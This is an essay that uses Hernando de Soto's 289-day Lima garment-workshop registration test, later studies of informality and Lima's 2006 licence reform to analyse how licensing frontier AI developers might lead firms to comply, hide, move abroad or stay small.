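# Hernando de Soto's Lima registration test and the licensing of frontier AI

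## Licensing, informality and the choice a developer faces

In the 1980s the Institute for Liberty and Democracy, a research institute in Lima led by the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, took 289 days to legally register a small garment workshop with one worker, as Crisis Magazine's *Peru's Silent Revolution* reported in 1987. De Soto argued that burdens of this kind kept ordinary Peruvians working outside the law. Since 2023 US senators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed requiring licences for developers of the most capable AI models, which raises the question of whether licensing would have the same effect on them. The comparison joins two separate literatures. Writing on AI and informality, such as Tan's *AI and the Informal Economy* (2026), concerns informal workers who use AI tools. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) cites de Soto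 on the value of registered property as collateral for loans.

### Terms

A licence is permission that a person or firm must obtain before starting an activity and that an authority can refuse. For example, a bar may need the council's approval before it sells alcohol. Registration, or filing, means notifying an authority of an activity, as the owner of a new car does with a department of motor vehicles. Registration becomes a licence in practice if the authority can refuse to accept it.

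AI proposals often fall near the line between registration and licensing. Hadfield, a legal scholar, wants a national registry in which developers would disclose a frontier model's size, the sources of its training data, the tests they ran on it and the risks they know of. They would not have to meet any standard. But commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check that a model's registration was valid, and the government could suspend a registration, a power Hadfield compares to an "off-switch". Such a registration is close to a licence, even if the law doesn't use that word. Licensing can also be de facto, when a procedure is voluntary in law but firms dare not skip it, such as getting a safety certificate that all large shops require before they will stock a product. Governments have already tried different approaches within this range. The United States reviewed models before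 release in 2026, China registers AI services, and India has tried a permission rule.

Informality is carrying on an otherwise lawful activity without registering, getting a licence or paying taxes as the law requires. A minibus driver who carries paying passengers without a route permit is informal, but one who robs them is a criminal. Bromley (1990), in *A New Path to Development?*, explains de Soto's distinction by saying that informal people use illicit means to reach licit ends. The AI counterpart would be a company that trains an ordinary coding assistant without the required permit. Someone who trains a model to help build a biological weapon would not be informal in this sense, and their reasons for avoiding the regulator have little to do with how long the paperwork takes.

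A training run is the computation that uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a model before training as an empty structure of random values that becomes capable only by working through enormous amounts of data. Training Falcon, a 2023 open-source language model, took 60 days on 384 specialised chips, according to *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay published that year in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Deployment means making a trained model available to the public, to customers or within an organisation, for example by opening a chatbot website. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at the time, so OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in early 2023 but no longer is.

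### The decision rule

Suppose an activity earns the same basic profit whether or not it is legal. Legal status adds some value, because banks lend to registered firms and cautious customers buy from them. It also brings an entry cost, the one-off cost of becoming legal, which includes fees, lost time and delay, and a recurring cost of staying legal, such as taxes, audits and reports. An actor who stays illegal avoids all of this and runs the risk of a penalty. The detection probability is the chance that an authority finds the unlicensed activity, and multiplying it by the penalty gives the expected penalty. The basic profit appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the actor becomes legal if

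value of legal status + (detection probability × penalty) ≥ entry cost + recurring costs

with every term covering the same period. These are the terms economists use to sort policies towards informal firms. Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025), in *Informality*, a review of the research, separate the cost of entering the formal economy from the cost of remaining in it, and weigh both against the benefits of formality and the enforcement that makes informality costly.

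An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. A small developer values legal status at 20 and faces an entry cost of 50, recurring costs of 50 and a penalty of 200, all in thousands of dollars over five years. The chance of detection is 10%. The left side is 20 + 20 = 40 and the right side is 100, so the developer stays illegal. If the government abolishes the entry cost, the right side falls to 50, and the developer still stays illegal. If the government instead keeps the entry cost and raises the chance of detection to 50%, the left side becomes 20 + 100 = 120, and the developer applies for the licence. It would still apply if the entry cost rose to 70. With the original costs, the developer's decision changes at a detection probability of 40%.

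De Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie (2013) surveyed small firms in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, for *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?*, and their results give real values for most of these terms. Registering a sole proprietorship cost R$236, or about $118. For the median firm, with one worker, staying legal then cost about R$750 a year, roughly 5% of its annual income. Only 2% of owners said they had ever paid a fine for informality, and the average fine was R$2,340. Even if all those fines fell within a single year, the expected penalty was about R$47. An owner who gets the R$236 waived is therefore still some R$700 a year worse off for being legal, unless legal status brings in that much. De Andrade and colleagues note that the survey missed firms that inspectors had already driven out of business, so the true risk was probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to close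 the gap. This fits the review by Ulyssea and colleagues, which found that enforcement produced the largest moves into legality and cheaper entry did little.

Owners decide whether to register based on the fees and delays they expect, and in Belo Horizonte those expectations were often wrong. Among owners who gave a figure, the average guess at the cost was R$1,304, more than five times the real fee, and owners expected the process to take 51 days when it took seven to nine. A developer would also be guessing, especially about detection, because nobody publishes the odds that an inspector will notice an unlicensed training run.

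The rule also assumes that the actor can pay the entry cost at all. BBVA OpenMind describes informality as partly a calculated exit from the legal economy and partly exclusion from it. A seamstress is excluded if her savings would not cover the fees, even if legality would repay them later. For a frontier developer, an application fee would be trivial next to the cost of training a model, which Hadfield puts at tens of millions of dollars. The main burden of getting an AI licence would probably be the wait, because a model held for 289 days could reach the market after a rival's next one.

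Smaller AI firms have met entry costs closer to those in de Soto's Lima test. *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021) follows a driverless-car start-up through its permits. The company found no explicit instructions, needed at least eight months to get from technical readiness to commercial service, and spent 42% of its annual budget on regulatory matters, against an average of 13% for software companies. This is only one firm, in a business where accidents can kill people, and the 42% includes both entry and recurring costs. But regulation more generally weighs harder on small firms than on large ones. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to staffing, because a large company can afford a compliance team while a small one must pay consultants or build the expertise from nothing.

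An AI licence could differ most from a workshop's registration in the value of the legal status it gives. Owners in Belo Horizonte named modest advantages, such as a bank account in the firm's name (51% of them) or sales to companies that insist on registered suppliers (39%). Hadfield's registry would require every commercial buyer to insist on a registered developer. An unregistered developer would then lose most of its lawful business customers, so the value of legal status, the first term of the rule, could outweigh all the other terms even without inspections.

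### Four responses other than compliance

The rule compares only two options, compliance and concealment. A developer that finds a licence too expensive has others.

A developer can hide the activity, which is the only response that amounts to going underground. It can do so fully or partially. Ulyssea and colleagues distinguish firms that never register from firms that register but comply only in part, for instance by employing some workers off the books. Owners in Belo Horizonte guessed that other firms declared, on average, 46% of their revenue. For AI, the full version is an unlicensed training run, and the partial version is a licensed developer reporting less computation than it used. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that malicious actors can ignore a licensing requirement and train anyway. That may be true, but de Soto's claim was about people with lawful aims who were kept out by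 the burden of registration. Making a licence easier to get would bring in the people he described, but not malicious actors.

Unlike a workshop that sews for its neighbourhood, an AI company can move abroad, training a model in one country and selling access to it in another. Hadfield would require foreign developers to register before selling to domestic businesses. A government would still have no leverage over a developer content to sell only in other countries.

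A firm can stay below the size at which a rule applies. In Belo Horizonte, a formal firm with two or more employees had to hire an accountant, at about R$300 a month, and a fairly successful firm with two workers faced annual costs of around R$6,580, or 27% of its income. De Andrade and colleagues suspect that some firms under-reported their workers to qualify for the simpler regime. An owner who stops at one worker obeys the law, unlike one who conceals a second. The same distinction applies to AI rules that use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay under the threshold breaks no rule, though the regulator may have fewer models to examine than it expected.

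A developer can also give up the activity or postpone it. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an entrepreneur describes how the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process helped push her company away from AI health products that she believed could save lives, and towards a business she considered more profitable but less useful. No one sold the products without approval, and patients never got them. If a licence covers only release to the public or to customers, a developer can put off applying and let its own staff use the finished model in the meantime. Hadfield leaves open whether registration should cover purely internal deployment.

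These alternatives change what enforcement achieves. The table uses the invented costs from the worked example, again in thousands of dollars, and adds two developers with different basic profits.

| Basic profit | Comply | Hide, 10% detection | Hide, 50% detection | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 70 | 130 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | −20 | 40 | −40 | 0 |

At 10% detection both developers hide. At 50% the more profitable one applies for a licence and the other closes, because compliance would cost it more than it earns. An authority that counted only unlicensed developers would record both outcomes as successes. The table omits two other options, moving abroad and staying small, and a developer that can do either cheaply might choose it at any level of detection. Tougher enforcement reliably makes hiding less attractive, but the developer then becomes legal only if the licence is worth its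 price.

### Licensing a training run and licensing a deployment

Smith divides the making of a frontier system into hardware, training and deployment, and argues that a government could license each. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a frontier model in them and another to offer the model to customers. Licensing only deployment would come too late to prevent some dangers, such as the theft of a model from a badly secured computing cluster before its developer applies to release it. Smith also describes a compromise in which only deployment requires a licence, but to get one the developer must show that it trained the model safely. This would protect the public from carelessly trained models that are offered for sale, but not from those that the developer never intends to sell.

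A licence to train would apply to few organisations, because few can pay for a frontier training run. The number that would need a licence to deploy depends on how the law defines deployment. If it means the developer's first release, the applicants are the same few companies. If it covers every business that builds the model into a product, there could be many thousands. Once a developer uploads a model in full, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone who downloads it can deploy it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules on models concentrate the burden on developers and leave users free, while rules on uses give developers room to experiment. They prefer to regulate the large developer as a company.

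The fewer businesses a regulator has to watch, the more likely it is to detect unlicensed activity. Belo Horizonte had an estimated 402,744 informal businesses out of 561,310, far more than inspectors could visit. A regulator with a handful of frontier developers to watch could station staff at every one. A training licence therefore starts out much easier to enforce than the licences de Soto studied, while a licence for each use of a model starts out about as hard to enforce as those were.

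AI as Normal Technology disputes that only a handful of developers will remain able to train powerful models. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. The essay expects the same trend for language models, so that any fixed level of capability eventually comes within reach of more actors than a government can police. On that view, a training licence would work for a few years at most. A licence required only for frontier models avoids this problem because those models stay expensive to train, but it stops covering older models as the frontier advances. That is acceptable if the main danger lies in capabilities nobody has seen before. But if a model of a certain ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, it remains dangerous after the frontier has moved on, and by then many more people will be able to train one.

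## The Lima garment workshop test

De Soto's test measured one term of the decision rule, the entry cost. To find out what it took to register a small firm in Lima, he tried it instead of asking lawyers for an estimate. In a speech that the American magazine *Reason* printed as *What's Wrong with Latin American Economies?*, he explained that "we went out and started firms ourselves".

### How the team registered the workshop

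The test took place between 1980, when de Soto founded his institute, and 1986, when the institute published the result in *El Otro Sendero*. The English edition, *The Other Path* (1989), names de Soto as the only author, but Mitchell (2005) notes in *The work of economics* that de Soto wrote the original with Enrique Ghersi, a lawyer and economist, and Mario Ghibellini, a writer.

De Soto describes the workshop as having two sewing machines and standing on the outskirts of Lima. Crisis Magazine calls the company fictitious, since the institute set it up only to find out what registering it would take. A team of four students, one of them a lawyer, spent six hours a day going from one office window to the next. They had decided to pay a bribe only if they could not get an approval without one. Officials asked for bribes ten times, and the team paid twice. The firm became legal after 289 days.

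By then the team had obtained eleven permits, according to *Informality, Firm Size and Economic Growth* (Erickson, 2002), which takes the number from *The Other Path*. Crisis Magazine counts eleven ministries and municipal offices. In Goldstein's later radio report, *How Corruption Affects The Time It Takes To Do Business*, the eleven permits came from seven ministries. The magazine and radio counts agree if the other four offices were municipal.

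A later survey, *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002), gives an idea of what such permits were for. It lists eight procedures for starting a company in Lima in 1999. Two concerned taxes, two concerned labour law, and the survey classes the other four as screening, a category that ranges from registering the company to, in some countries, proving that its owner has no criminal record. The survey's standard firm was larger than de Soto's workshop, so its list would not match his exactly.

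The institute put the cost of registration at $1,231, or 32 times the monthly minimum wage. That sum combines fees and other direct expenses with the profits the owner would have earned if the workshop could have opened at once. The split matters because a government can abolish a fee overnight but can reduce lost profits only by deciding faster. Crisis Magazine and Erickson both report only the total. The monthly minimum wage was about $38.50, and registration took 289 days, or nine and a half months. If the workshop would have earned its owner only the minimum wage, delay accounted for about $365 and direct expenses for the remaining $865 or so. Delay was the larger part only if the workshop would have earned more than about $65 a month. For the standard firm in 1999, Djankov and colleagues put Peru's official expenses at 20% of annual income per head, or 53% with the value of the entrepreneur's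 time included, so time made up well over half of the total.

De Soto's later accounts vary a little. In *The Mystery of Capital* (2000) he gives the same $1,231 but equates it to 31 monthly wages. The original 32 fits the institute's other figures better, because the institute put the cost of applying for state land at $2,156, or 56 monthly wages, which also implies a monthly wage of $38.50. In Goldstein's report, de Soto recalls 278 days at eight hours a day, which is fewer days than in the original account but about 28% more hours. Neither difference affects the argument, and the figures published closest to the test are the ones to use.

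### Eleven permits, not hundreds of steps

De Soto's figure for registering the workshop is eleven permits, so the popular version of the story, in which the team completes more than a hundred steps, is wrong. His figures in the hundreds come from the institute's investigation of what it would take for poor families to build legally on vacant state land around Lima. Getting permission took 207 steps in 52 government offices, and obtaining legal title to the land took 728 steps.

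| Legal procedure in Lima | Permits or steps | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the garment workshop | 11 permits | 289 days | $1,231 |
| Licensing a small shop | – | 43 days | $590.56 |
| Getting permission to build on state land | 207 steps in 52 offices | 6 years 11 months | about $2,156 per person |
| Getting title to that land | 728 steps | – | – |
| Getting recognition of a bus or taxi route | – | 26 months | – |
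| Getting authorisation for a street market | – | more than 12 years | – |

The numbers probably became mixed up because de Soto usually presented the workshop and the land together. A passage from *The Mystery of Capital*, quoted on the religion website Patheos, opens with the garment workshop and its 289 days, and within a few lines gives the 207 steps and the 728 steps. *Regulatory Reform in Peru*, by Schuck and Litan, two American advisers to the institute, describes "more than 200 stages" for acquiring land and gives the 289 days for a small manufacturer in the next paragraph. A reader who remembers the workshop because it is the better story, and the steps because the number is so large, could easily combine them.

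The sources also use different units. The 207 are forms in the Reason speech, administrative steps in *The Mystery of Capital*, and stages in Schuck and Litan. A permit is a larger unit than any of these because getting one can take several forms and visits, so the workshop's eleven permits must have taken more than eleven steps. Still, the land application averaged about four steps per office, and at that rate eleven permits would take about 44 steps, well below 207.

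Land also became the more influential half of de Soto's work. Priest's *Before Hernando de Soto's The Other Path* describes how the United States adopted property titling as a development policy after Ronald Reagan praised de Soto's book at the United Nations in 1987. From 1996, Peru's government issued 1.2 million titles in four years with help from the World Bank. People who know de Soto through this later campaign probably saw the land figures first.

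### From the price to the choice

De Soto thought the 289 days explained why so many Peruvians worked outside the law. His institute estimated that 48% of the working population did informal work, which produced 38.9% of the country's output, as reported in *The Other Path*, Levy's (1989) review of de Soto's book. De Soto rejected the suggestion that Peruvians were dishonest or culturally unsuited to legal business, and said they stayed informal "because the cost of the law is enormous".

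This is plausible for owners who could not raise 32 months' minimum wages. But the test measured only the time and money needed to register. The students were going to register the workshop whatever it took, so their persistence does not show when a real owner would have given up, or whether one would have registered if the process had taken a week. To learn that, researchers have to observe real owners' decisions and compare owners who face a slow or expensive process with similar owners who face a quicker or cheaper one. The test had no such comparison group, and researchers could make the comparison in Lima only years later, after the city reformed its municipal licence.

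The institute's land figures come closer to showing what people chose. De Soto reported that in 1985 there were three legal transfers of land in Lima and more than 282 invasions, in which groups of families occupied government land and built on it. The legal route took almost seven years, and hardly anyone followed it. But there was no similar city with a much faster legal route to compare Lima with. Some of the families might have invaded anyway because they could not afford to buy land, however quickly the state sold it.

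A single application also gives little idea of what was typical, and 289 days could be too low or too high. Students with legal training could presumably fill in forms faster than the people de Soto had in mind, many of them migrants from the countryside who could barely read, which would make the figure an underestimate. The rule on bribes may have had the opposite effect. The team refused eight of the ten requests, but an owner in a hurry might have paid all ten or hired someone with connections. Djankov and colleagues report that in Georgia the official route to a registered company took 69 business days and $375 in fees, while a legal advisory firm would do it all in three days for $610. Timing only the official route there would have greatly overstated the wait for an owner who could pay the extra $235.

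Critics argued to de Soto that informal entrepreneurs were avoiding taxes, not paperwork. He replied that they already paid plenty. Peru raised little from income tax and a great deal from taxes on goods such as petrol, and informal operators ran 95% of public transport. Lima's street vendors paid a daily charge that brought the city twice as much as property tax raised from the entire formal sector in Peru. His reply shows that informal workers contribute, but it doesn't answer the objection. A bus driver pays the petrol tax with or without a permit, so the tax cannot affect the decision to get one. The extra tax that comes with registration can, and de Soto's reply leaves it out.

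His own figures suggest that the extra burden was large, though most of it was not tax. Of every $7 a small legal firm paid to the government, he said, $1 was tax and $6 went on bribes, social costs and red tape. If so, abolishing the 289-day wait would have left a heavy recurring cost that the test did not measure. Schuck and Litan name labour law, which the test also left out, as a further reason to stay informal. Formal employers found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and corporations had to share profits with their workers. A workshop with one worker could ignore such rules for a while, but an owner who hoped to hire ten people could not.

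### The comparison with New York

De Soto's institute repeated the exercise in New York City and finished in four hours. He concluded that a Peruvian had to work 433 times as long as a North American to start a small business. That ratio is 289 days at six hours a day, divided by four hours, which assumes that the students worked every day of the week. Crisis Magazine describes the process as lasting ten months, so the 289 were evidently calendar days. If the team worked only on weekdays, the ratio is closer to 310.

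Bromley objected that de Soto often falsely implied that business in rich countries was almost unregulated. He thought the US tax and immigration authorities could be as slow and costly for honest people as for anyone else. He also noted that New York State had an Office of Business Permits and Regulatory Assistance, which suggests that permits there were not trivial to get. He nevertheless found de Soto's account of Peru's bureaucracy "innovative and convincing".

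The 1999 figures from Djankov and colleagues partly support both men. Starting a company in New York took four procedures and four business days. But France required 15 procedures and Italy 16, while Peru required eight, the same as Belgium and the Netherlands. Bromley was therefore right that rich countries could require as much paperwork as Peru or more. Peru was unusually slow, however. Its eight procedures took 83 business days, compared with 33 in Belgium and 31 in the Netherlands, and only nine of the 85 countries studied were slower. These figures date from more than a decade after de Soto's test, when Peru had already made it easier to start a firm, so they cannot show how large the gap was in the 1980s.

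New York was also a poor comparison for showing that entry costs cause informality. It differed from Lima in wages, courts, banks, policing and much else, and any of these differences could have caused a lower rate of informality in New York.

### Who produced the number

Bromley observed that *The Other Path* ignores many conventions of academic social science. It has 271 pages, one statistical table and no appendices, and it attributes most of its numbers to the institute's own research. He also said the institute's main aim was to influence public opinion and policy, and that academic debate was a lesser concern.

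Mitchell, a political theorist, argues more broadly that the people who design a policy partly decide what economists will find when they study its effects. Economists can rarely test their ideas in a laboratory, so they compare groups that a policy has already created. His example is Peru's land-titling programme, which grew out of de Soto's work. A study by the economist Erica Field found that households in neighbourhoods the programme had reached worked many more hours outside the home. Field's explanation was that people with a title no longer had to stay in to guard the house.

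Field's method required that the order in which neighbourhoods got titles be unrelated to how much people there worked, but Mitchell argues that the two were closely related. De Soto's institute ran the first round as a demonstration, in central Lima and in some of the least poor informal districts, where jobs were easier to reach. About a third of the households still waiting for the programme, but none of those already reached, were in Huancayo. This highland city was crowded with refugees from Peru's civil war, and many families there lived on aid, work at home and occasional farming. The difference in working hours could therefore reflect differences between places rather than any effect of titles. Mitchell also cites several studies that found titles did not noticeably improve poor households' access to business loans, the benefit de Soto had promised.

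The workshop test is not Mitchell's target, and his statistical objections do not apply to it because it compared no groups. His history of the institute is more relevant. The Atlas Foundation, which promoted free-market think tanks around the world, helped to set up and fund the institute, and the foundation's founder advised de Soto on how to organise it. The institute was therefore campaigning against paperwork as well as timing it. This is no reason to think that anyone invented the 289 days, but it does bear on which obstacle the institute chose to measure. If the students had followed a workshop owner through a first year of taxes, or through an attempt to dismiss a worker, they would have come back with a different number and perhaps a different explanation of informality. De Soto put the 289-day figure straight to political use, saying in the Reason speech that the reform Latin America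 needed was "taking away the 289-day barrier".

### Counting procedures in 85 countries

Djankov and colleagues acknowledged a large debt to de Soto and set out to measure the same thing in 85 countries. They worked from documents instead of using a student team. For each country they collected the official rules for starting a company in 1999, checked them with government agencies, and commissioned at least one report from a local law firm. To make countries comparable, they described one standard company that was domestically owned, had limited liability and between five and 50 employees, and operated in the country's largest city.

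They then recorded the number of procedures, the time and the cost. A procedure was any separate occasion on which the founder had to deal with an outsider such as an office, a notary or a bank. In Bulgaria, for instance, collecting the registration certificate and paying for it at a bank counted as two. Time was the official minimum in business days, assuming the founder knew all the rules in advance and dealt with several offices at once where possible. Cost covered official expenses, as a share of the country's annual income per head. They left out bribes and bureaucratic delay, both of which de Soto's team had experienced, so their figures are closer to a lower limit on what a founder would go through.

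Even the lower limits were high in most countries. The number of procedures averaged about ten and ranged from two in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. The minimum time averaged 47 business days and ranged from two in Australia and Canada to 152 in Madagascar. Official costs averaged 47% of a year's income per head, but were under 0.5% in the United States and over 450% in the Dominican Republic. The richest quarter of countries required about seven procedures on average and the rest about twelve.

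Countries with more procedures also had more corruption and larger unofficial economies. Among countries with similar incomes, those with ten fewer procedures had less corruption, by roughly the difference between Italy and France. The estimates also imply that a country with twice as many procedures as another at the same income level would have an unofficial economy larger by about 4.5% of national output. Without the adjustment for income, the figure would be about 10%, so differences in income account for more than half of the raw association.

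These results fit de Soto's account, but a correlation across countries could have other causes. Corrupt officials may invent procedures so that they can charge people for getting through them. Djankov and colleagues favour this explanation, which they call the tollbooth theory, partly because more democratic governments required fewer procedures even at the same level of income. If they are right, corruption causes red tape as well as resulting from it, and a reformer who abolishes one permit may find that officials soon create another. Alternatively, a country with weak courts and a weak press might regulate new firms heavily because it has no other way to restrain bad ones, and the same weaknesses would let unofficial business flourish. Djankov and colleagues adjusted for measures of press freedom and the courts and still found no sign that more procedures brought better results, but they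 concede that they cannot rule this explanation out. The estimates of unofficial activity are also rough, since they come from different studies of different years.

The study also tested whether the procedures protected the public. Countries that screened new firms more heavily did not have less water pollution or fewer deaths from accidental poisoning. But the study measured only the general paperwork that every new firm faced, because its standard company was exempt from environmental permits and industry-specific rules. It therefore offers little evidence about licences for dangerous activities such as running a chemical plant.

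Erickson used an early version of the same data to test another part of de Soto's argument. De Soto had found that clandestine factories in Lima kept to ten workers or fewer in any one place to avoid attention. Erickson reasoned that if high entry costs push small firms into hiding, countries with more procedures should have fewer legal factories, and those factories should be larger on average. In manufacturing data from 36 countries, those with more procedures had, if anything, more and smaller legal factories, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence against de Soto, because the data leave out services, where much informal work takes place, and some of the national figures date from the 1970s.

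### Doing Business and its successor

The World Bank, which had paid for the data collection by Djankov and colleagues, turned their method into a yearly report, *Doing Business*, which first appeared in 2003. It ranked countries by how easy it was to start and run a firm. Goldstein traces the idea to de Soto. The ranking gave governments a reason to shorten the procedures it covered, and a country could rise by doing so even if no informal firms then registered.

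The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021, after reviews found irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. The first edition of its replacement, *Business Ready*, came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It supplements experts' answers about the rules with surveys of firms about what happens in practice. This is somewhat closer to de Soto's approach of going through the process and timing it. But the surveys sample registered firms with at least five employees, so they would miss an unregistered workshop with one worker and two sewing machines.

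## Lima's later licence reform and free-licence trial

In January 2006 the municipality of Lima made one of its licences much quicker and cheaper to get, which made possible the comparison that de Soto's 289-day test lacked. Mullainathan and Schnabl (2010), in *Does Less Market Entry Regulation Generate More Entrepreneurs?*, compared the year before the change with the year after and found that the number of new licences rose almost fivefold. In 2008 researchers at GRADE, an economic research institute in Lima, offered a random group of small firms, nearly all unlicensed, money and help to get a licence, but most did not get one.

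Both studies concern the municipal operating licence in the Cercado, Lima's old centre. In Peru, the national government first incorporated a new firm and gave it a tax number, and then the district gave it permission to operate from its premises. The reform changed only the district's part. Some owners got only the tax number, because banks would usually lend to them and courts would usually hear their cases without the municipal licence. For these owners, the licence added little of the value that de Soto expected from legality.

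### The old procedure

An owner bought an application form and returned it with a plan and description of the premises, which a licensed architect had to certify. The municipality then checked the trade against an official list. Retailing was on the list, but newer trades such as information technology were not. Every owner in an unlisted trade had to file a separate application, even if the municipality had already approved an identical business. The civil safety authority, the land registry and an architect each inspected the premises, as did two more agencies in the historic district. The location also had to meet zoning rules.

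Much of the delay protected nobody. Only the head of the licensing department could sign a licence, so the office issued none when that person was out. The safety authority had never published its requirements, so owners could not prepare for the inspection and many had to repeat it. In the mid-1990s the municipality reserved part of the historic centre for bookshops, theatres and entertainment, but opticians moved in instead, and only a few of them completed the exemption process.

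The district had 13,948 active licences and more than 50,000 business premises. Mullainathan and Schnabl conclude that at least three quarters of businesses had no licence. *Business License Simplification*, a 2009 evaluation by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), gives the municipality's estimate as 64%. The IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, had helped the municipality design the reform. Only about 30% of people who bought the form got a licence.

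### Drop-out per visit

The median successful applicant visited the municipality eight times. As an illustration, suppose that applicants were equally likely to give up at every visit, regardless of how the earlier ones had gone. If 30% survive eight visits, the share that survives each one is the eighth root of 0.30, or about 86%. A loss of 14% per visit compounds quickly:

- after 11 visits, 0.86¹¹ ≈ 19% of applicants remain
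- after 207 visits, 0.86²⁰⁷ ≈ 0.000000000003% remain

De Soto's workshop needed eleven permits, and a permit could take several visits, so on this assumption fewer than 19% of real owners would have finished the process. The figure of 207 comes from his separate count of the steps for building on state land.

The result for 207 visits is absurd, which shows how crude the assumption is. If Lima's three legal land transfers of 1985 had all followed the 207-step route, the formula would require about 100 trillion applicants. People differ in determination, and those who remain after five visits are less likely to give up at the sixth. Visits differ too, since paying a fee is easier than passing a safety inspection. The answer is also very sensitive to the starting figure. Using the IFC's pre-reform average of 11 visits instead of eight raises the survival rate per visit to 90% and multiplies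 the chance of surviving 207 visits by about 5,000.

Most applicants seem to have dropped out near the start. In 2004 the municipality sold 3,916 forms, but by the IFC's count owners filled out only 1,343. If that count is right, about two thirds of buyers stopped before officials had anything to examine, perhaps because they learned they needed an architect. Simplifying the application would then have kept more people in the process than merging the later visits.

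### Licensing first and inspecting afterwards

The reform gave each owner a single contact person, who dealt with the other offices. One inspection replaced the separate ones, and the municipality published a list of what the inspector would check. It also updated the zoning rules and the list of trades, and lowered its fees. One of the two economists attended a workshop that helped design the reform and was surprised at how simple the ideas were. For example, people had complained before that office managers had no deputies, and nothing had happened. Mullainathan and Schnabl argue that such problems persisted because people who have yet to open a business have no lobby, while some officials were collecting bribes under the old system.

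The most important change was that the municipality could license low-risk businesses before inspecting them. It began to sort businesses by risk, and expected about 78% to count as low-risk. Under Municipalidad Metropolitana de Lima's *Ordenanza N.º 857* (2005), premises in a low-risk trade qualified if they covered no more than 100 square metres, were not in a ruinous building or a historic monument, and held no dangerous goods. Once the owner signed a sworn statement, paid for the inspection in advance and promised to obtain a safety certificate by a deadline, the municipality could issue a permanent licence immediately. It would revoke the licence if the owner refused to admit the inspector or failed to get the certificate. Small firms other than bars, discos and gambling businesses could also choose a provisional licence, which lasted 12 months and required only a form, a fee and a permitted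 location.

This was still a licence, because the municipality could refuse an applicant in the wrong zone, but for a low-risk shop it worked much like registration. A slow inspector had previously left a shop without a licence, but now the shop kept its licence while it waited. Mullainathan and Schnabl report that it kept the licence permanently if the inspector never came. Officials told them that inspectors had lost much of their power to delay applications and had become less likely to fail a business.

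Fewer failures could mean less extortion or less scrutiny. Mullainathan and Schnabl argue that the reform probably did not weaken public protection, because businesses had to meet the same legal requirements as before. But a rule about safe wiring protects customers less if the inspector comes months after opening, or not at all, and the study did not count fires or accidents. The national safety authority evidently had doubts, since a 2007 decree brought back inspection before licensing for some small businesses, such as those near a school or church. A detailed inspection could take up to 45 days. *Licencias de funcionamiento 2023*, a municipal fee list, still lists inspection before licensing as a requirement for high-risk buildings.

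Inspecting after granting a licence works best if revoking the licence ends the danger, as closing a café with bad wiring does. Withdrawing permission from an AI model would not end the danger if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

### What the reform changed

Mullainathan and Schnabl interviewed owners who had recently obtained a licence, in two rounds before the reform and one comparable round after it.

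| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to get a licence | 40 days | 16 days |
| Mean time | 110 days | 15 days |
| Average cost, including consultants | $212 | $124 |
| Visits to the municipality | 8 | 2 |
| Inspections | 4 | 2 |
| Owners who reported paying a bribe | 9% | 4% |

The municipality issued 1,758 new licences in the year before the reform and 8,517 in the year after. Preliminary data for the following year pointed to about 3,500. Mullainathan and Schnabl infer from two figures that roughly three quarters of the increase came from businesses already operating without a licence. The drop to 3,500 would reverse 74% of the rise, which fits a backlog of existing firms that each applied once. In the interviews before the reform, 78% of new licence holders said they had operated informally first. The remaining quarter of the increase came from new businesses, so only that part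 could be expected to last.

Later records make even that uncertain. The IFC counts 4,171 licences in 2007 and 1,978 in 2008, with the 2008 figure only 16% higher than in 2005. It attributes the fall to a change of manager at the licensing office and the 2007 safety decree. A change in the law probably contributed too. From August 2007 a single licence could cover a whole shopping centre, so shops inside no longer needed their own. About 40% of the licence holders interviewed before the reform had been in a shopping centre.

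Of the 8,457 new licences that the IFC counts for 2006, 5,393 were temporary. These provisional licences cost $50, against $150 for a permanent one, and appealed to owners who doubted that their business would last a year. The IFC overestimates the share of the district's 36,000 or so unlicensed businesses that had obtained a licence by the end of 2008. It reaches its figure of 40% by dividing all 14,606 licences issued in three years by 36,000, which counts a shop twice if it moved from a provisional licence to a permanent one, and includes businesses that opened after the reform. The permanent licences alone come to 9,213, or 26%.

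The study compared the Cercado before and after the reform but had no unreformed district as a control, so it cannot rule out other causes. The reform is still the most likely reason for such a large and sudden jump. The IFC had expected a rise of only 20% in the first year. The figures in the table are less reliable than the licence counts, because each round covered only about 50 firms, all of which had completed the process and obtained permanent licences. A few very slow cases could account for much of the 110-day average, and the IFC gives 60 days for the same period. The fall in reported bribes was small enough to be due to chance.

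Both before and after the reform, the most common reason owners gave for getting a licence was to avoid fines and bribes. Inspectors rarely closed unlicensed shops, but they did fine owners, and some owners reported paying bribes. In terms of the decision rule, the reform lowered the entry cost, but the main benefit owners saw in a licence was still a smaller expected penalty.

### The offer to unlicensed firms

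The GRADE trial began in spring 2008 with a survey of 604 very small businesses. In *Is there demand for formality among informal firms?*, Jaramillo (2009) reports that 540 had no licence and 64 said they had a provisional one. Most of the firms had a single worker, and the average premises measured 32 square metres. Average profits were about $490 a month, three times the minimum wage. The researchers picked about half of the firms at random and offered them guidance and help with the licence fee. Jaramillo writes that the offer covered part of the fee at first and all of it by the end. Of the 232 firms that received the offer, 59 got a licence, or about one in four.

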